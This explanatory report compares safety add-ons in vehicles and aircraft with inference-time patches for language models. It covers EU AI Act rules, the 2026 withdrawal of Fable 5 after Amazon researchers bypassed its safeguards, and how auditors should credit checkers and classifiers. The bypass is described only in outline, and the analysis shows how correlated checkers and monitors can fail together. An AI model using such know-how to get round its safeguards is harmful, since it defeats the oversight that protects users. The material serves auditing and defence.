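Full Self-Driving has raised a similar problem with warnings. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) concerns a possible failure to detect poor visibility and alert the driver. The system drives by camera, so if the warning depends on the same cameras, glare or fog can impair the driving and the warning at the same time.

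Changing the driving software doesn't guarantee a lasting fix either. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, recalled its software because its cars were passing stopped school buses, and finished updating the cars on November 17, 2025. Most of the incidents NHTSA identified in its investigation happened after that date, so the agency opened another inquiry into the remedy. The incidents had not stopped, although closer attention from schools and the press may have increased the number of reports.

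### Electronic stability control

A car skids when its tyres can't supply the grip that a turn requires. Electronic stability control (ESC) leaves that hazard in place, and corrects the car's direction before the skid becomes too large. It works in three stages, many times a second:

1. Sensors read the steering angle, the speed of each wheel, the sideways acceleration, and the yaw rate, which is how fast the car is turning about a vertical axis.
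2. A computer works out how fast the car should be turning, given its speed and the position of the steering wheel.
3. If the car is turning too little or too much, the computer brakes one or more wheels separately and may reduce engine power.

A simple formula for the expected yaw rate is

r = v · δ / (L + K · v²)

Here v is the speed, δ the angle of the front wheels in radians, L the distance between the front and rear axles, and K a constant that describes how much the car tends to run wide in a turn. A car travelling at 25 metres per second (90 km/h) with its front wheels turned by 2 degrees, an L of 2.7 metres and a K of 0.003 should turn at about 11 degrees per second. If the sensor measures only 6, the front tyres are sliding and the car is running wide, so ESC typically brakes the inside rear wheel to pull the nose into the turn. If it measures 18, the rear is swinging out, and ESC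 brakes the outside front wheel to straighten the car.

Electronic stability control (ESC) can't create grip, so a car that enters a bend much too fast will still leave the road. The 145 Autopilot crashes on slippery roads happened in cars that had ESC.

Mercedes-Benz first sold a car with ESC in 1995, so regulators had years of crash records before they had to decide whether to require it. NHTSA compared models from just before and just after they got ESC as standard equipment. To allow for differences in how much people drove them, it counted two kinds of crash: single-vehicle crashes, which ESC might prevent, and crashes it could hardly affect, such as being hit while stopped. The effectiveness is

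E = 1 − (S₁ / C₁) / (S₀ / C₀)

S is the number of single-vehicle crashes and C is the number of comparison crashes, with 1 marking cars that have ESC and 0 marking cars that don't. Suppose the older cars had 200 single-vehicle crashes and 400 comparison crashes, and the newer ones had 132 and 400. The ratio of single-vehicle to comparison crashes falls from 0.50 to 0.33, a reduction of 34%.

That was also NHTSA's estimate for passenger cars in its 2007 rule. For sport utility vehicles, which roll over more easily, the estimate was a 59% reduction. Comparing versions of the same model removes many of the differences between buyers and between cars, although it is not a randomised trial and newer cars may have had other improvements.

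In 2005, Congress told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration to write a rule to reduce rollovers. The agency chose to require electronic stability control (ESC) because it expected the system to save 5,300 to 9,600 lives a year once every light vehicle had it. It estimated that ESC would add about $111 to the cost of a vehicle that already had antilock brakes. The requirement took full effect for new light vehicles in September 2011.

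The rule requires ESC to pass a test at 80 km/h in which a machine steers the car sharply one way and then the other. One second after the steering stops, the car's yaw rate must have fallen to 35% of its peak or less. The car must also move at least 1.83 metres sideways (less for heavy vehicles), so a maker can't pass by building a car that barely responds to the wheel. Drivers may have a switch to turn ESC off, but ESC must come back on the next time they start the car, and a lamp must warn them if ESC has a fault.

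NHTSA also checked the results after the rule. A study it published in 2011 linked ESC to a 23% drop in fatal crashes for cars and 20% for light trucks and vans. These drops are smaller than the 2007 figures because they cover all fatal crashes, including many that ESC can't prevent. The agency later estimated that ESC had saved nearly 2,000 lives in 2015, when many older cars on the road still lacked it.

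### What made the difference

| Addition | Independence from the failure | Reliance on human attention | Evidence from real use | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original MCAS | Poor: the fault that triggered it also confused the pilots | High | None before approval | A change to the manual after the first crash |
| Revised MCAS | Better: two sensors, but of the same type | Lower | No crash traced to it in four years | Further sensor data required by law |
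| Autopilot update | Poor: Autopilot encourages the inattention it guards against | High | 20 early crashes, but no published rate | Inquiry opened after four months |
| ESC | Good: its own sensors measure the skid | Low | Years of crash data before the rule | Repeat studies |

An assessor who treats human correction as an independent layer of protection would overestimate the safety of both the first MCAS and Autopilot. Boeing counted on pilots to correct an MCAS error, but the faulty sensor that triggered MCAS also set off alarms that distracted them. Tesla counts on drivers to correct Autopilot, but long stretches of good automatic driving give them less reason to watch the road. Telling a chatbot's users to check its answers has a similar weakness, because people who have often found it right will probably check less.

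ESC mostly avoids this problem because the driver doesn't have to notice the skid or respond to an alarm. It still depends on the driver to steer correctly, since it takes the position of the steering wheel as the intended direction and will help the car go that way even if the driver has chosen wrongly.

The evidence available before approval also differed, because skids are common and false angle-of-attack readings are rare. NHTSA could count crashes with and without ESC, but no affordable number of test flights would have shown how often pilots failed to cope with a false reading. For rare failures, regulators have to rely on analysis and on tests that create the fault deliberately, so it is crucial that those tests are realistic.

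These cases are famous, and three famous cases can't show how often added protection succeeds. Many additions work for decades without attracting an investigation.

### Where the comparison with language models is weak

A crash is usually easy to recognise, and the police or an investigator often record it, whereas many false answers go unnoticed and two careful graders may disagree about whether an answer is false. Even with crashes, NHTSA had to set aside about half of the Autopilot reports. Road safety agencies can also divide crashes by miles driven, while AI companies have no standard unit and may count errors per claim or per answer.

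Language models also change much faster than cars or aircraft. NHTSA could study ESC over several years because the cars it compared stayed much the same. Anthropic replaced Fable 5's biology classifier within about two months of the model's launch, so a study as long as NHTSA's would describe a product that no longer existed. The Autopilot inquiry already has this problem because Tesla adjusted part of the remedy within months.

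People also adapt their attacks to a chatbot's safeguards, whereas ice on a road doesn't look for a weakness in ESC.

AI companies are better placed than carmakers to measure whether an added protection works. A popular chatbot may answer more questions in a day than a regulator could collect crash reports in a decade, and its developer can randomly give some users the patched version and others the unpatched one, if the failure is mild enough for that to be ethical. If people then checked a random sample of answers from both versions without knowing which version produced each answer, the trial could measure the patch's effect on ordinary errors within days.

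## What do AI laws and regulators accept as a fix?

The European Union's AI Act gives safe design priority over added protections, as EU machinery law does. But it judges the whole AI system, so a company may be able to count a checker as part of the design. American officials have no comparable rule. In June 2026 they forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, then let both return after the company added a classifier and made several promises. US consumer protection agencies let the company choose the fix and check whether it has evidence for what it tells buyers.

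### The three steps in Article 9

Article 9 of the AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as software for hiring, credit scoring and medical diagnosis. Most general chatbots fall outside it. The provider, meaning the company that puts the system on the market, must reduce the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights until what remains "is judged to be acceptable". Paragraph 5, in the official text on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, sets out three steps:

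1. The provider eliminates or reduces risks "in as far as technically feasible" through the system's design and development.
2. Where appropriate, it adds mitigation and control measures for risks that it cannot eliminate.
3. It gives the organisations that use the system the required information and, where appropriate, training.

Suppose a company sells a tool that summarises and ranks job applications, and the summaries sometimes invent a gap in a candidate's employment. The company could retrain the model, switch from sampling to greedy decoding, add a checker that compares each summary with the CV, or tell recruiters to read the CV themselves. Retraining clearly belongs to the first step, and telling recruiters to read the CV belongs to the third. The Act doesn't specify which step covers greedy decoding or a checker.

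A decoding rule fits the first step best, because every language model product needs one and the developer has to choose it. A checker is harder to classify. The first step concerns the design of the AI system, and under the Act, a model is only one component of a system. A checker that ships with the tool is another component, so adding it is arguably a design decision. ISO 12100, the machinery standard, rules out this argument by excluding guards from inherently safe design, but Article 9 has no such exclusion.

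On the other hand, if every built-in checker counted as design, the second step would have little left to cover. "Control measures" also naturally describes a program that blocks bad summaries while the model keeps producing them. A checker therefore probably belongs in the second step. Even if a court treated it as design, the company would also have to retrain the model if that would reduce the risk further, because the first step requires it to reduce the risk as far as is technically feasible.

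The Act is more lenient about misuse. *Recital 65*, part of the Act's preamble, says that measures against foreseeable misuse should not require the provider to give the system specific additional training, though it encourages providers to consider it. Recitals guide how courts read a law but do not bind them. If recruiters might use the tool to guess which applicants are pregnant, the company could cite this recital and rely on a filter. It could not do so for the invented employment gaps, because those arise when recruiters use the tool as intended.

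Article 9 also requires the provider to set metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" in advance and test the system against them before sale. Because this duty applies to the system, the provider can test its model with the checker running. The provider must also review the risks for as long as the system is in use, which should include reviewing any change to the checker.

### How much reduction is enough?

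The Commission's 2021 draft required providers to reduce risks through design "as far as possible". The final law replaced this with "in as far as technically feasible" and limited the duty to identify risks to those that are known or "reasonably foreseeable". Legal scholars agree that the wording became softer but not on what it now requires. There are at least three readings:

- Literal: the provider must take every technically feasible design measure that reduces the risk.
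- As low as reasonably practicable: it may stop when the cost of a further measure is grossly out of proportion to the benefit.
- Cost–benefit: it may stop when a further measure costs more than the harm it would prevent.

Whether a patch excuses a company from retraining can depend on which of these readings applies. Suppose the hiring tool would cause €2 million of harm to applicants. A checker costs €0.2 million and prevents 60% of whatever harm remains when the company adds it. Retraining costs €1 million and prevents 75%.

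| Order | First measure prevents | Second measure prevents | Required under cost–benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker, then retraining | €1.2 million for €0.2 million | €0.6 million for €1 million | Checker only |
| Retraining, then checker | €1.5 million for €1 million | €0.3 million for €0.2 million | Both |

Under the cost–benefit reading, a company that starts with the cheap checker never has to retrain. Under the literal reading it must also retrain, and probably under the middle reading too, since retraining would cost €1 million, which is less than twice its added benefit. A defender of cost–benefit analysis would answer that the checker alone is cheaper for society, because its cost and the remaining harm total €1 million, against €1.4 million with both measures. But the company would pay for the retraining, while the applicants bear the harm. Article 9 also lists design first, which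 suggests that the company should consider retraining before it counts the checker's benefit.

The phrase "technically feasible" doesn't refer to cost, so a cost–benefit reading has to rest on vaguer words, such as "appropriate" and "acceptable". The European Parliament proposed adding an explicit reasonableness test to paragraph 5, but the final law left it out, which is some evidence that the law doesn't imply one. A softer reading has some support, because legislators dropped "as far as possible" and the Act's stated aims include supporting innovation. The legal scholar Martin Ebers argued in 2025 that the Act does not generally let a provider accept more risk because its system is especially useful. EU medical device rules, by contrast, call for weighing risks against benefits.

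Courts are unlikely to settle this soon. A set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. European standards bodies are writing technical standards that providers can follow to show compliance. These will probably describe how to manage risk but not specify how many invented employment gaps are acceptable.

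### Safeguards outside a general-purpose model

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Developers of the most capable ones must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as a model helping someone carry out a large cyberattack. They can show compliance by following the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, and Meta refused.

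Although these rules apply to models, the code accepts safeguards outside the model. It doesn't rank its examples of safety measures, which include filtering the training data, training the model to refuse, screening inputs and outputs, and limiting access to vetted users. A developer may use any measures that are appropriate and withstand attacks, including jailbreaks and further training by an attacker.

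The choice must also suit how the developer releases the model. Checkers are a weaker choice for downloadable models, since anyone can run the weights without them. A developer can rely much more on a checker if the model stays on its own servers. But the more its judgement that the risk is acceptable depends on the checker, the more thoroughly the code requires it to test the checker.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5

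Anthropic relied heavily on such safeguards when it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. As with the later 5.2 versions, the two were the same model, but the public Fable had stronger safeguards, and Mythos went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity.

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way past some of Fable's safeguards. On June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). Officials and Anthropic then held several calls. The next day Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter imposing export controls.

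The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, with civil and criminal penalties for disobeying, according to NewsTimes' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which is based on a copy seen by Bloomberg. The requirement also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

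The order covered Mythos as well, although the safeguards Amazon had bypassed were Fable's. Lutnick did not explain why, but a likely reason is that the two share a model. If Fable's classifiers failed completely, its users would have the abilities Anthropic had reserved for Mythos's partners. Officials were also already worried about who could use Mythos. The White House told Axios that an organisation with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had gained access to it. A source close to Anthropic said the company had withdrawn that access without any threat of export controls.

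Mythos returned before Fable, although it had fewer safeguards. On June 26 Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos to a list of approved organisations and to its own foreign employees, while the restrictions on Fable stayed in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that more than 100 US companies and agencies were approved. The government could approve Mythos's users by name, which was impossible for Fable because it was open to the public.

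Anthropic trained a classifier that it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, but with more false alarms, adding to those already caused by Fable's wide safety margin. The Commerce Department withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable became publicly available again on July 1.

### How serious was the finding?

Officials described the bypass as grave. FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports their claim that Amazon and five other companies found a workaround that unlocked the underlying model's full cyber abilities. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) quotes David Sacks, who has advised the White House on AI, as saying it allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon". Digital Today reported that the administration had the National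 Security Agency review Amazon's findings and judged the evidence sufficient.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the finding narrow and said it had turned up only a few minor software flaws that were already known. Two weeks later, the company said that Fable had identified a number of vulnerabilities and had written code showing how to exploit one of them. In Anthropic's tests, less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested on the exploit, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

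That comparison is the most concrete evidence on either side, but it comes from the company whose product was at stake, and few outsiders have seen Amazon's report. Those who knew something about it mostly supported Anthropic. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) cites two security experts. Alex Stamos, who had spoken to technical staff involved in the dispute, said the findings did not appear unique to Anthropic's models. Katie Moussouris, who had read the findings, said they did not involve mass exploitation. Other experts told CyberScoop that nobody had shown a way to reach the dangerous new abilities that worried officials.

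The public evidence therefore favours Anthropic's description of what Amazon's researchers obtained. It is weaker on what a more determined attacker could have obtained by developing the bypass further. Officials may also have had unpublished information. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Semafor report that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the bypass. But the basis for that suspicion was unclear, and Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access to Mythos in their talks.

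The two sides also had no common measure of severity. After Fable's return, Anthropic published a draft scale from 0 to 4, which it is developing with partners that include Amazon. It has four components:

- how far the bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily an attacker could learn of it

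If a bypass scores zero on the first component, its overall rating is zero. As Anthropic describes it, Amazon's finding would rate at or near the bottom.

The draft illustrates the first component with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A bypass that led a model to discover the flaw at that time would have been dangerous, but the same bypass would rate zero today because every security scanner detects Log4Shell. This is a sensible way to measure how much one product adds to an attacker's options. However, the rating falls whenever rival models improve, even if all the models together have made attacks easier, which is a drawback for a regulator. If every developer used its competitors as the baseline, it might turn out that none of their bypasses counted as serious.

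### An undisclosed order and suspected motives

Neither the Commerce Department nor Anthropic published the June 12 letter. In the copy Bloomberg saw, Lutnick cited laws on civilian technology that a foreign military could use for intelligence, but he did not say why these two models needed controls. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* concluded that the order probably relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under that law, the department can send a company a private letter saying that it needs a licence. The department has often used such letters to restrict sales of chip technology to China, but it had never issued one this broad.

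The legal question depended partly on how well Fable's safeguards worked. Rozenshtein points out that using a model over the internet may not count as an export, because the weights never leave Anthropic's servers. Some of the model's answers might count if they contained information for building cyberweapons. To justify banning all foreign use on that basis, the department would have had to show that the classifiers could not reliably stop such answers. It withdrew the controls before any court ruled on this.

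Many observers suspected a political motive for the export order. Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order when it came. Nolan reports that Dean Ball, who had briefly worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, said he could not tell whether the order was "lawfare" against Anthropic or extreme caution about national security.

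The White House denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute. An official said that the government had singled out Anthropic's models because no other model on the market had reached Mythos's level. If officials were worried about what a deeper bypass would expose, this explanation is compatible with Anthropic's finding that weaker models could reproduce Amazon's results. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 later that month. This suggests that the government's concern went beyond one company, although a request before launch is much milder than an order to withdraw a product.

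*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the liberal think tank Center for American Progress, takes a position between the two. It accepts that the restrictions may have been legitimate and that another administration might have imposed them too, but argues that the government's secrecy and record of targeting opponents leave little reason to trust its motives. The public record doesn't settle whether the restrictions were legitimate.

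The two sides disagree about whether Anthropic refused to fix the problem. Sacks said officials asked its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to repair the safeguards or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. A source close to the company told FOX Business that the first call contained no details, only a request to take Fable down within 90 minutes, and that Anthropic never refused to fix anything. If Sacks's account is right, officials were willing from the start to accept a repair to the safeguards. None of the published accounts mentions a demand to retrain the underlying model.

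### Why did the controls end?

Nobody has shown that the new classifier was the deciding factor, though it is an obvious explanation. Anthropic published the figure of over 99% without giving the number of tests or saying how much the testers varied the wording. Even for that one technique, if 1% of attempts got through and each attempt were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic says the rare answers that get through are not detailed enough to help an attacker, and its monitoring might catch a user who kept trying.

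The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body within the Commerce Department, examined Fable's safeguards before and after the change. According to Anthropic, the centre's researchers agreed that the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". The centre does not appear to have published a report of its own. If its praise applies to both the old and new safeguards, it cannot explain why the department imposed controls and withdrew them in the same month.

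Lutnick gave a different reason in his public statement, quoted in FOX Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, citing an evaluation of the models' "diversion risks". In export control, diversion means a product reaches someone who is not supposed to have it. His letter to Anthropic, which Reuters saw, linked the decision to three commitments, according to Sobhan. The company would actively look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

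Anthropic also promised to give government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, supply computing power for government research, and monitor reports of serious jailbreaks around the clock. Because the classifier and these promises came together, the outcome doesn't show how much either one mattered. There is no public comparison of Fable's safeguards before and after the change, which could have shown what the classifier added. The case is evidence that the US government will let a model return without any reported change to its weights, but it doesn't show that a classifier alone would be enough.

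Other developers can learn little from the decision about what they would have to do in the same position. After the 737 MAX crashes, the Federal Aviation Administration listed the safety issues Boeing had to resolve and explained how each had been resolved. The Commerce Department published nothing similar for Fable. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) criticised the government's approach as volatile and confusing for markets. In August the administration completed a voluntary framework for testing advanced models but declined to publish it. The Information reported in early November that the administration was still refusing to release details.

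### Claims made to buyers

Consumer protection law generally allows a company to use a patch, a training fix or neither, as long as its claims to customers are true and it has evidence for them.

In September 2024, the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, announced a settlement with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software uses generative AI to summarise patients' conditions and treatment for hospital staff. At least four large Texas hospitals had given the company patient data. Pieces advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000. Paxton's office alleged that this and similar figures were probably inaccurate and might have misled hospitals about the product's safety.

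The settlement imposed no fine. For five years, whenever Pieces advertises a measure of its product's accuracy, it has to explain what the measure means and how it calculated the result, or have an independent auditor substantiate the claim. It must also tell customers about the product's known limitations and about harmful uses that it knows of or could reasonably discover. Pieces denied breaking the law and said it had stated its hallucination rate accurately. The case settled, so no court decided whether the figure was correct.

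The disclosure terms address an ambiguity in what a severe hallucination rate measures. The rate depends on whether the company counts errors per summary or per statement, who decides what is severe, and when the company counts. If a model invents a drug allergy and a checker or a doctor removes it before the summary reaches the patient's record, one company might count an error and another might not. Both methods can be legitimate, but the second measures the model together with the checks and review around it, rather than the model alone. A hospital that plans to use the software without the same review needs to know which method produced the rate. Even with a clear definition, supporting a rate this low from testing alone would take hundreds of thousands of summaries without a severe error.

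The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can bring similar cases nationwide under its authority over unfair or deceptive practices. It expects a company to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before advertising it. In 2025 it took action against Workado, which had advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC said the underlying model had been built to classify academic writing, and independent tests found it only 53% accurate on general text. The claim failed because the evidence did not cover the conditions in which customers used the product, and a claim about a patch can just as easily fail for the same reason.

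The FTC is now examining the safety practices of the largest AI developers. In mid-October 2026, it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation, begun that summer, of possible consumer protection violations. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, according to Axios, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic has said that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

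A subpoena is a demand for evidence, not a finding of wrongdoing. As of early December, the FTC does not appear to have accused either company of breaking the law. If the investigation leads to a case about safeguards, the companies' internal test records could become central. A developer that tells customers a classifier blocks 99% of a certain kind of attack would need to show how many attacks it tried, how it chose them, and that customers were using the version it tested.

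## How much credit should an auditor give an inference-time patch?

Regulators mostly leave it to the company to show that its fix works. An auditor judging that evidence must decide how much credit, meaning risk reduction, to give each safety measure. Chemical engineers decide this with a standard method called layer of protection analysis (LOPA). Its rules for what gets credit suit inference-time patches well, but its numbers must be applied with more care.

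### Layer of protection analysis

LOPA deals with one accident scenario at a time. According to AIChE, the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, it combines estimates of how often the cause occurs, how likely each layer of protection is to fail, and how severe the result would be. The main calculation is

accident frequency = frequency of the cause × P₁ × P₂ × … × Pₙ

Each P is the probability that one layer fails when the plant needs it, which engineers call the probability of failure on demand.

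Suppose a reactor loses its cooling once every ten years. An alarm then sounds so that an operator can stop the reaction, but the operator fails to do so one time in ten. A relief valve should then release the pressure, but it sticks one time in a hundred. The reactor bursts 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 times a year, or once in 10,000 years. If the company's limit is once in 100,000 years, it needs either another layer of protection that fails no more than one time in ten, or a safer reactor.

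The same calculation works for a chatbot, where a checker's probability of failure on demand is its miss rate. If a model gives 20,000 wrong answers a month and the checker misses a tenth of them, 2,000 reach users.

Most of LOPA's rules concern which safeguards may enter the multiplication at all. Engineers Ireland, a professional body, lists four criteria:

- Specific: the layer prevents the particular event in question. A checker that compares doses with a table does nothing about a missing warning that two drugs interact.
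- Independent: the performance of other safeguards does not affect it. A model that reviews its own answers fails this criterion.
- Dependable: it reduces risk by as much as its stated failure probability implies. A checker that times out on long answers may not.
- Auditable: someone inspects and maintains it at set intervals. For a checker, this means keeping logs and test records that an outsider can read.

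The consultancy Primatech warns that engineers often misjudge which safeguards qualify, and that a safeguard may qualify for one scenario but not another. An auditor can therefore give a patch credit only for a named failure.

Analysts usually want a failure probability of 0.1 or lower before they give any credit. By that rule, the Llama-2 verifier that caught 78% of unsupported answers would get none, because it missed 22%. This seems too strict for software. Plant engineers use round numbers and wide margins because they often have little data on a particular valve. A company can test a checker on thousands of answers and give the checker credit for the measured reduction.

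### When layers fail together

Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if the layers fail independently. Two independent layers that each fail 10% of the time will both fail 1% of the time. Now suppose that 20% of each layer's failures come from a cause that defeats both layers at once. With that much common-cause failure, the chance that both layers fail becomes

0.2 × 0.1 + (0.8 × 0.1)² = 0.02 + 0.0064 = 2.64%

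The first term is the shared failures, and the second is the chance that both layers fail separately. The table extends the calculation to other shares and to a third layer of the same quality.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Two layers both fail | Three layers all fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00% | 0.10% |
| 5% | 1.40% | 0.59% |
| 20% | 2.64% | 2.05% |
| 50% | 5.25% | 5.01% |
| 100% | 10% | 10% |

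If each layer fails 10% of the time and the failures are independent, adding a third layer cuts the combined failure rate by a factor of ten. But if 20% of each layer's failures come from a shared cause, the third layer cuts the rate by less than a quarter, because adding similar layers can never bring it below 2%.

AI companies often describe their safeguards as layers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, for example, lists training the model to behave well, running it in a closed-off environment, blocking harmful requests and monitoring what it does. An auditor can learn little from the number of layers without some evidence about what could defeat several of them together.

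A single fault can defeat both a model and the patch meant to catch its errors. If a legal retrieval system and the program that verifies its answers share an out-of-date document collection, the verifier will approve answers based on an overruled case. A model and its patch may also both fail in a language that none of the developer's tests covered, or a single disguised request may fool both the model and the classifier in front of it. The original MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX had a flaw of this kind, because the faulty sensor that triggered it also confused the pilots who were expected to counteract it.

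### How alike are models' mistakes?

Many checkers are language models, and language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, on one set of test questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If each question has four options, two models that picked wrong options at random would agree only a third of the time.

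Errors matched more often when the models came from the same developer, shared a basic architecture, or were both accurate. The last finding is a problem for companies, which want both the model and its checker to be accurate, because upgrading the two together may make them less independent.

We can estimate a miss rate from the 60%. Suppose a checker answers each question itself and raises an alarm if its answer differs from the model's. It misses a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake. If it is wrong on half of the questions that the model got wrong, and 60% of those errors match, it misses 30% of the model's wrong answers. If the errors matched at the random rate of a third, it would miss 17%. The results of Jin and colleagues suggest that a model that checks itself is likely to miss far more.

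Adding more checkers helps less than it seems to. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) cites a study of panels of AI judges titled *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. The usual formula for the number of independent votes that n equally correlated votes are worth is

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1) · ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between any two votes. For nine judges to be worth two, ρ must be about 0.44. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.3 independent ones.

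Changing the form of the check can reduce the overlap. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) tests this on formal specifications, which are mathematical statements of what a program should do. Models wrote several specifications for each programming task, either in one formal language or in two. The researchers then measured how often two wrong specifications had the same meaning. Using two languages lowered this rate from 25.2% to 21.9% on one collection of tasks and from 10.1% to 5.7% on another. The second drop is large but the first is modest, so a company can't assume that a different format makes its checker independent.

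An auditor can avoid most of this guesswork by running the checker on errors that the deployed model made. The miss rate on those errors already reflects the effect of any misconceptions the checker and the model share. Correlation estimates matter mainly when a company counts several checkers, or when it measured the checker on another model's errors.

### Showing that a failure is rare

Suppose a company tests a product n times and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result is the one that makes this chance 5%:

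(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If n trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, often called the rule of three. After 300 clean trials, the company can claim a failure rate below 1 in 100. To claim a rate below 1 in 100,000, the figure Pieces Technologies advertised for severe hallucinations, it would need about 300,000 clean trials.

A single failure raises the requirement considerably.

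| Failures seen | 95% upper bound | Trials needed to show a rate below 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 300,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 474,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 630,000 |

The rule also assumes that the trials are independent, that they resemble real use, and that graders notice every failure. A company that writes 300 questions and uses a program to rephrase each one a thousand times gets 300,000 prompts, but much less evidence than 300,000 separate questions would give. If graders notice only 80% of failures, the company needs 375,000 trials with no observed failures to support the same claim.

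A popular chatbot can produce 300,000 answers very quickly, but grading them by hand at five minutes each would take 25,000 hours, or about 14 years of full-time work for one person. An automatic grader is faster, and people can recheck the answers it flags. They won't see the failures it misses, so the company also has to measure the grader's miss rate.

Testing the model and the checker separately looks like a way to save work. If the model errs no more than once in 1,000 answers, and the checker misses no more than one in 100 of those errors, users see an error at most once in 100,000 answers. By the rule of three, 3,000 clean answers would support the first figure and 300 caught errors would support the second. (Two 95% bounds used together give at least 90% confidence.)

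The 300 errors are hard to collect, because a model that errs once in 1,000 answers has to produce about 300,000 answers to make that many. Testers can plant errors instead, but detectors tend to do better on planted errors than on the model's own, so an auditor should give results on planted errors less weight.

### Seven tests for a patch

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, sets out five steps in *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*. The developer states what its safeguards against misuse must achieve, describes the safeguards it will use, collects evidence that they are good enough, plans how to keep assessing them after release, and justifies its conclusion that all this is sufficient. The guidance concerns misuse, but the same steps suit safeguards against hallucination.

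For the evidence step, the research on decoding, retrieval and checkers suggests seven tests that an auditor could ask for.

| Test | How to run it | Problem it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Simplest baseline | Compare the patch with the cheapest alternative, such as greedy decoding or one added instruction | The gain comes from a poor starting point |
| Sham patch | Replace the patch's signal with random noise, random documents or random blocking | The gain has nothing to do with the stated mechanism |
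| New data, current model | Use questions the developer did not have, and the model now on sale | The patch fits an old test or an old model |
| False alarms | Count the harmless requests and correct answers that the patch stops | The product is safer only because it does less |
| Patch off | Run the same questions without the patch | The model is much worse than the product appears |
| Control | List everyone who can change or disable the patch, then disable it on purpose | The patch can disappear without anyone noticing |
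| Repeat | Run the tests again after each change to the model, prompt, checker or documents | The evidence describes an earlier product |

The first two tests would have exposed the weakness of visual contrastive decoding early, since greedy decoding beat it and random noise worked as well or better. Sham tests for other patches are just as easy to build. A sham checker would block the same share of answers at random, and a sham retriever would supply random pages of similar length, as *RAG-Safety-Bench* did.

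In the baseline and patch-off tests, both versions should answer the same questions. Suppose a patch corrects 40 wrong answers out of 1,000 and spoils 15 right ones, a net gain of 25. By chance alone, the difference between the two counts would vary by about √(40 + 15) ≈ 7, so a gain of 25 is convincing. If the patch corrects 210 answers and spoils 185, the net gain is also 25, but the chance variation is about 20. The second patch may have no benefit on average, even though it changes nearly 400 answers. An auditor can't see this difference if the company reports only the net gain.

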